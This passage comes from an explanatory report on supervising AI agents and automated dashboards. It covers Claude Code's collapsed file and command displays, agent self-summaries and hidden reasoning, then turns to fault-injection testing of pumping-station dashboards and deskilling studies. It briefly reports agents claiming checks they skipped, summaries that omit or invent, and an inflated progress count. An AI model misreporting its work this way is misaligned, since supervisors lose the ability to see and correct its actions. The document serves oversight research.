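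Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained the company's reasons on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. When the tool first came out, its model could work for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. Newer models ran for minutes, hours or days and produced far more output than a text window could show clearly. Anthropic's staff had tried the new design for over a month, and he wrote that most users preferred it, though he gave no figures. Anyone who wanted the names could turn on "verbose mode", which his team had changed to show them.

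Many users on the forum objected. A chief technology officer explained that in a large program, files with "payment" in their names may belong to unrelated parts of the business, and wanted to see in the first three seconds which files the agent had picked, so as to stop it or move on to other work. Another user asked what anybody could do with the number of files. A user who relies on a screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud, wrote that verbose mode was no substitute, because a listener has to hear every line. One commenter, however, wanted an option to hide all the code.

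The users had the better argument about file names. "Read 3 files" looks the same whether the agent is in the right part of the program or the wrong one, and the user needs to interrupt only if it is in the wrong one. Cherny was right that nobody can read days of output, but a file name is already a brief summary of the file. Neither side showed how many people were affected, and forum posts can't settle that because they mostly come from people annoyed enough to write.

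On 17 February, Anthropic added the current file or search pattern under the collapsed line while the agent is working. The tool discards these names once the step is finished, so the fix helps someone watching live more than someone who returns later to see what happened. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, a patch from an outside developer, restores the names permanently.

Shortening a command on screen can hide a dangerous part of it. *(constructive) feedback on new inline chat terminal UI in default/collapsed state*, a February 2026 post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, reports that the collapsed view cut commands off. The agent usually began by changing to another folder, and a long folder name could fill the visible space before the real command started.

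Claude Code had a related weakness until 17 April. It didn't always show a command in full if the first of several lines was a comment, which is text that the computer ignores. A user could therefore see a harmless comment such as "list the files" without seeing the command below it that deletes them. Since 30 October, one of the tool's approval lists has blocked users from approving any action they can't read in full, even if the only problem is that the window is too short. Enlarging the window takes a moment, and other builders would do well to copy this restriction.

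Some displays replace the list of actions with the agent's own report. In Claude Code's focus mode, the user sees only the agent's final message, so in April Anthropic had the model write fuller summaries there. This makes the supervisor depend on the agent she is supervising, and if the agent misunderstood the task, its report will probably contain the same misunderstanding. A log that ordinary software writes as each command runs doesn't depend on the model's account, though it can have faults too. In February, Anthropic fixed a progress indicator that had overstated how many actions an agent had taken.

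A display can also mislead by omission. Until early November, Claude Code's main view showed nothing when the automatic safety check had no answer about a helper agent's action. Anthropic then added a notice.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a display may show a summary of it instead of the original. In a separate post, Cherny wrote that Claude Code had started hiding the reasoning because most people don't look at it, and that skipping the summaries made the tool respond faster. Users could turn the summaries back on. The model still reasoned as before, but the transcripts on the user's computer did not contain the raw reasoning either.

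Several users in the file-name dispute had found the agent's reasoning useful for catching wrong assumptions early. But one of them had often seen the agent list things it needed to examine and then not examine them. The reasoning is therefore useful for early warnings but unreliable as a record of what the agent did. A summary of the reasoning is even less reliable because, like any summary, it can omit or invent things.

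### What each remedy catches

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to source lines | Invention and overgeneralisation | Omission | The reader's time |
| Fixed fields | Omission of anything on the list | Anything nobody listed | Design work and more careful log entries |
| Verbatim critical values | Altered numbers, dropped warnings | Critical lines that the software doesn't recognise | Screen space and upkeep of the rules |
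| Second model as checker | Some errors of each kind | Errors that the checker overlooks | False reports to review |
| Expandable log | All four, if somebody reads it | All four, if nobody does | Clicks and reading time |

With links, the summary of the pump log would show "line 8" after the sentence about the oil sample, and the operator could find out in seconds that the result isn't due until Monday. Ordinary software can check that line 8 exists but can't easily check that it supports the sentence, and wrong sources were the most common problem in the EBU study. Links don't help with the missing warning about pump 4, because the summary has no sentence about it to link.

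Fixed fields are better at preventing omissions. A summary could always begin with "Equipment not to be started", followed by "Faults that came back" and "Results still to come", which would also correct the emphasis. But if the language model fills in the fields, it may wrongly write "none" in the first one. It is safer to have the fitter tick a box when he takes the guard off, and let ordinary software copy his entry into the field. This works only for the kinds of event the form's designer anticipated.

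Ordinary software can also copy critical values and warnings, such as "44 amps" and "Do not start pump 4", to the screen word for word without passing them through the model. Telling the model to quote exactly is not enough, given what Gemini did to the radio segment. The weak point is the rule for recognising critical lines, because software that looks for "do not" will miss a fitter's warning to "leave pump 4 alone".

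A second model can check the first one's work. *AgenticSum* (2026) describes a system that marks the passages in a clinical summary that the source doesn't support and then revises them. It could find the invented oil result, but not a missing warning, because an omission leaves no passage to mark. Its developers asked people to compare summaries before and after revision, but every draft they used contained some invented content, so the comparison can't show how often the system makes a good draft worse.

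Checkers for omissions take up more of the reader's time. Both clinicians confirmed about three of the ten omissions OmitEHR proposed per summary. If a person needs half a minute for each proposal, checking one summary takes five minutes. For the benefits office with 300 applications a week, that is 25 hours, or most of one caseworker's week. Reading only the top proposal would take a tenth of the time, but OmitEHR did no better than the GPT-5-mini checker on the top proposal.

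An expandable log lets the user see everything with a click. It works best if the software keeps the source data in a form that other tools can read. Tessl, which sells software for coding agents, describes a viewer that a frustrated programmer built for Anthropic's Claude Code. The viewer reads the session logs on the user's computer and reconstructs each file read, edit and search. He could restore this detail only because Claude Code had hidden it from the screen without deleting it.

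### Whether readers open the sources

Links and expandable logs protect only readers who use them, and there is little evidence on how many do. The EBU report notes that the *Financial Times* has lost 25% to 30% of its search traffic, and suggests that AI answers may be drawing readers away from publishers. The drop is consistent with many people reading only the answer, but it may have other causes. Newspaper readers also have less reason to check an answer than an operator who will be held responsible if a station floods.

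Trust probably reduces checking further. In BBC research cited in the EBU report, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Cherny's remark that most people don't look at the reasoning also suggests that few people check, although it comes from the company that hid the reasoning. The chief technology officer who wanted file names is an exception, because they checked for three seconds when a mistake was easiest to correct.

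A summary saves the most time when the source is long, which is also when people are least likely to read it. The ten-line log takes less than a minute to read, so the station should display the log itself. For a log of 500 lines, the builder should assume the operator won't open anything. He can put the copied warnings and calculated figures at the top, the model's text with its links below, and the full log at the bottom. An operator who never scrolls down will still see the warning not to start pump 4.

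## Testing an aid before and during use

A builder can watch operators work with a display to find out whether they open the readings behind it. The same test can show whether they make better decisions with the aid than without it, and what they do when the aid is wrong.

Suppose a water company has 25 pumping stations and 60 operators, and wants to install the same dashboard in all of the stations. The company records several weeks of readings and replays them on a training computer, where an engineer can simulate a blocked pump or a worn bearing. Each operator then works through cases in three stages.

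1. She has only the source data, meaning the forty raw readings and the log, and decides what to do about the pump.
2. She handles similar cases with the dashboard working correctly.
3. After several more correct cases, the engineer puts a fault into the dashboard without telling her.

The first stage gives the company a baseline for judging the dashboard. But operators improve with practice, so if they all started without the dashboard, that improvement would be mistaken for its effect. Half of them should therefore do the second stage first, and the two halves should also swap cases. The injected fault comes last for everybody, because operators who have seen the dashboard go wrong may use it differently from then on.

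*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for MITRE, lists requirements that a company can turn into further checks. For example, the machine should show its sources, its limits and how uncertain its information is, so a tester could ask operators where a number came from and how far off it might be. Some of the requirements don't suit an aid, such as quickly generating several courses of action, which would make the machine decision automation.

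### What to measure

In each case the company should record the operator's decision, the time from the first abnormal reading to that decision, and her workload and situation awareness. The NASA-TLX questionnaire is good enough for measuring workload. To keep the scoring fair, two experienced operators who aren't taking part list the acceptable actions for every case beforehand.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

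| | Source data only | Aid working | Aid with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who chose an acceptable action | 48 of 60 | 56 of 60 | 39 of 60 |
| Median time to decide | 9 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 57 | 42 | 42 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 70% | 78% | 50% |

Most operators don't know that anything is wrong, so time and workload look as good with the fault as without it. A company that measured only those two would miss the fault.

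Whether this dashboard is worth having depends on how often it fails and what the mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong decision normally costs £100, but one based on false information from the dashboard costs £3,000 because nobody notices it for hours. Over 1,000 decisions, operators with only the source data make 200 mistakes, which cost £20,000. If the dashboard has a fault in 2% of cases, operators using it make about 65 ordinary mistakes and 7 expensive ones, which cost about £27,500 in total. The dashboard then prevents nearly two-thirds of the mistakes but raises their total cost. If it has a fault in only 1% of cases, the total falls to about £17,100, which is less than the cost without the dashboard.

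### Asking questions while the screen is blank

Situation awareness is the hardest of these to measure, since an operator can choose the right action by luck. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. The tester stops the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks her about the situation. He then restarts the simulation and later checks her answers against its records.

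At a pumping station, a tester might ask the operator how high the water in the intake well is, which pump is behaving abnormally and why, and whether the well will overflow within an hour if nobody acts. An operator who knows the level but can't say what will happen next has read the screen without working out what it means.

Endsley reported in 1995 that stops of up to two minutes had no measurable effect on pilots' performance in simulated air combat. This is evidence against critics' objection that stopping the work disturbs it. Critics also object that a question can draw the operator's attention to a reading she would otherwise have ignored. The company can avoid this in the case with the injected fault by asking no questions until she has made her decision.

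SAGAT also tests memory, although an operator at work can look up the water level. In Vicente's DURESS experiment, students with the fuller display remembered individual readings less accurately but diagnosed the plant better. A test of exact values would have favoured the worse display, so most SAGAT questions should be about causes and what will happen next.

The psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues developed an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the screens stay on while the tester asks questions and times the answers. An operator who knows the answer, or knows where to find it, replies quickly. This method is closer to how people use a dashboard, but the questions give the operator extra work while she is trying to deal with a pump.

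### Which faults to inject

| Fault | What the engineer does | Clue the operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensor | Holds pump 3's flow reading at 50 litres a second while the simulated flow drops | The flow in the outgoing pipe no longer matches the pumps |
| Stale data | Stops all updates from pump 3 at 14:05 | The time of the last reading |
| Omitted exception | Removes "Do not start pump 4" from the summary but leaves it in the log | The log entry |
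| Wrong label | Swaps the names of pumps 2 and 3 on the screen | She stops one pump and the other one's flow drops to zero |

The stuck sensor also corrupts the source data, so an operator without a dashboard would have to deal with it too. To find out how much the dashboard adds to the problem, the company should test the same fault on a separate group who see only the forty readings.

*Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (Hora de Carvalho, 2024), which proposes a way to test operators and machines together, summarises the four kinds of automation failure that Skraaning and Jamieson distinguish. Some failures stay within one component. Others spread through several, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where a faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to a program that then pushed the aircraft's nose down. The other two kinds are designs that don't allow for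 people's limitations, and mistakes by people or organisations.

A sensor fault also affects the values and alarms that depend on the sensor, so the engineer should introduce the fault at the sensor. If the well-level sensor sticks, the calculated filling rate drops to zero and the high-level alarm never sounds. If the engineer changes only the number on the screen, the filling rate stays correct, which gives the operator a clue that a real fault wouldn't.

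Every fault in the test should leave at least one clue that the operator can find. If there is no clue, all 60 operators will miss the fault, and the company could have predicted that without running the test.

### The first failure and the number of operators

Each operator's most informative trial is the first one in which the aid fails. Until then she has only seen it work, as is probably true of most operators when a real fault occurs. Afterwards she knows the aid can be wrong and is likely to check it more often.

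A tester who gives five operators 12 faults each has 60 trials but only five first failures. The tester can use the other 55 to learn how well operators cope once they are suspicious, but should report the first five separately.

Even if no operator misses the fault in a test, the true miss rate could still be fairly high. If operators miss a proportion *p* of faults, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true miss rate of 5% and 60 trials, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if all 60 operators notice the fault, the company can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 5%. Lowering that limit to about 1% takes 300 trials without a miss, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limits.

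| First failures, all noticed | Miss rate that is still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The nuclear test of ecological displays had six operators. If the water company divides its 60 operators among the four faults, it gets 15 for each fault. A single miss among the 60 would raise the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

If each of the 25 stations has one dashboard fault a month, the company has 300 a year. Operators would miss 15 of them with a 5% miss rate, and three with a 1% miss rate.

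The arithmetic also assumes that one trial doesn't affect another, which won't hold if operators who have finished tell their colleagues about the swapped labels. The arithmetic applies only to faults like the ones in the test.

A company with eight operators can't get below 31% on its own. It can ask the supplier for results from other customers, or limit the harm a missed fault can do, for instance with a float switch in the well that sounds an alarm independently of the dashboard.

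### Why the aid's accuracy is not enough

A supplier's figures for an aid's accuracy are a weak substitute for a test with operators. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe an experiment in which people did several classification tasks with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. When people looked for fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better by itself. When they identified birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

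That experiment is part of their meta-analysis, which covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. They did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54, but people with its help still beat people without it by 0.74, a larger gain than average. Wilson and colleagues misread this comparison when they infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, because people with the AI's help fell short only of what the AI did alone.

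Little of this applies directly to an aid that recommends nothing. In most of the decision tasks, the AI made a complete decision and a person then made the final choice. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only experiments that reported how the AI performed alone. A dashboard showing the flow of pump 3 doesn't decide anything, so it has no such score. The gain of 0.64 over people alone is more relevant because it measures how much better people do with the machine than without it, but it comes mostly from machines that proposed a decision.

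The closest match is three experiments in which the researchers divided the task beforehand between the person and the AI. On average, these combinations beat whichever of the two did better alone by 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative.

In the meta-analysis, displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. This doesn't rule out a benefit from linking a status to the readings behind it, which are different from an explanation of a recommendation. But a company that adds an uncertainty range to its dashboard, as McDermott and colleagues recommend, should test whether operators make better decisions with it.

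### Monitoring the aid in use

Operators' habits change after the test, so the company should log when they open the source readings. Suppose they open the readings for 80% of alerts in the first month and 15% in the sixth. They may have learned which alerts are harmless, or they may have stopped checking. To find out, the company can look only at cases where the screen later turned out to be wrong. If operators opened the readings in three out of 20 such cases, they aren't checking when it matters. Managers shouldn't use the log to discipline operators, who would soon learn to open the readings without looking at them.

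Reviews of near misses can provide some of the information that accident reports lack. When an operator notices at the last minute that a pump has no guard, the reviewer should find out what the screen showed, what the log contained and what made the operator look. The reviewer should also record cases where the dashboard alerted someone to a problem they would have missed, so that the file doesn't contain only complaints.

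The company should retest the aid after an update. It can replay its recorded cases, including those with faults, through the old and new versions and compare the screens. If the software uses fixed formulas, the supplier should be able to explain every difference. If it uses a language model, the company should run each log repeatedly and check that the warnings always appear. It shouldn't treat 300 summaries of 20 logs as 300 independent trials, since the model may handle one kind of log badly every time. If the update changes what operators see, some of them should repeat the third stage with a fault they haven't seen before.

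### Skills when the aid is off

Regular practice without the aid helps prevent the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted, and the company can use the same sessions to measure any loss. The most discussed measurement of this kind comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The software resembles a machine-on-the-loop aid because the doctor decides whether each mark shows a real polyp and whether to remove it.

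Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After its introduction, the software was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without it, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

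The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study can't show that the software caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. That difference could be chance, but it could also mean that something other than the software had changed.

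The drop was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

The study prompted several letters. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors naturally practise a task less when a machine takes it over, and that this is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the machine is off or wrong. They recommend scheduled work without AI, and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

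Later studies have not found the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among experienced doctors, 28.3% of examinations found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before the AI period and 27.2% did after it, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss remains possible.

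The designs also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the pumping station should measure unaided skill during a period when operators still regularly use the dashboard, rather than after a month without it.

At a Japanese hospital, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found that adenoma detection in procedures without AI didn't decline over three years. But doctors may improve for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas, and found invasive cancers at more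 than twice the rate. The hospital hadn't randomly assigned patients, so the two groups may have differed despite the researchers' matching. The letter still makes a good case for choosing the measure carefully, because an aid could increase total findings while drawing attention away from the serious ones.

A company with many sites can get better evidence by installing the aid at randomly chosen sites first. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a study of this kind at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites that received the software, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that didn't. The sites without the software show how much rates changed anyway, which the Polish study couldn't show. But the American study measured the effect of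 having the software available, so it doesn't show whether doctors' unaided skill declined.

### Accepting, changing or withdrawing the aid

The company should write down its criteria before the test, when nobody has a result to defend. For the pumping stations, they might be:

| | Accept | Change and retest | Reject or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with the aid working | Better than with source data, or as good in less time | No better and no faster | Worse |
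| First failure | No miss in 60 for any fault that could flood a station | Misses that a better display could prevent | Misses continue after the change, and no separate alarm limits the harm |
| Time over a whole shift | A saving after alerts and checks | Alerts use up the saving | A loss even with fewer alerts |
| Use of source data | Operators usually open it when the screen is wrong | They open it less each month | They can't get to it, and the supplier won't fix this |
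| Work without the aid | As good as before the aid arrived | Worse, but practice restores it | Operators can't run the station by hand |
| Updates | The tested version is still running | An update changes what operators see | The supplier makes changes without notice and won't restore the old version |

The dashboard in the invented results would fail the first-failure test, since 21 of the 60 operators chose an unacceptable action when it had a fault. The company should find out which faults misled them, change the display and repeat the third stage with operators who haven't taken part before. It could perhaps recruit them from another water company, because its own 60 have already experienced a first failure of the dashboard.

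If the dashboard shows an open valve as closed, or an update makes it display instructions such as "switch to pump 4", the company should turn off that part of the screen the same day rather than wait for a review. This is safe only if the gauges still work and the operators still know how to use them, so each station should run an occasional shift without the dashboard.
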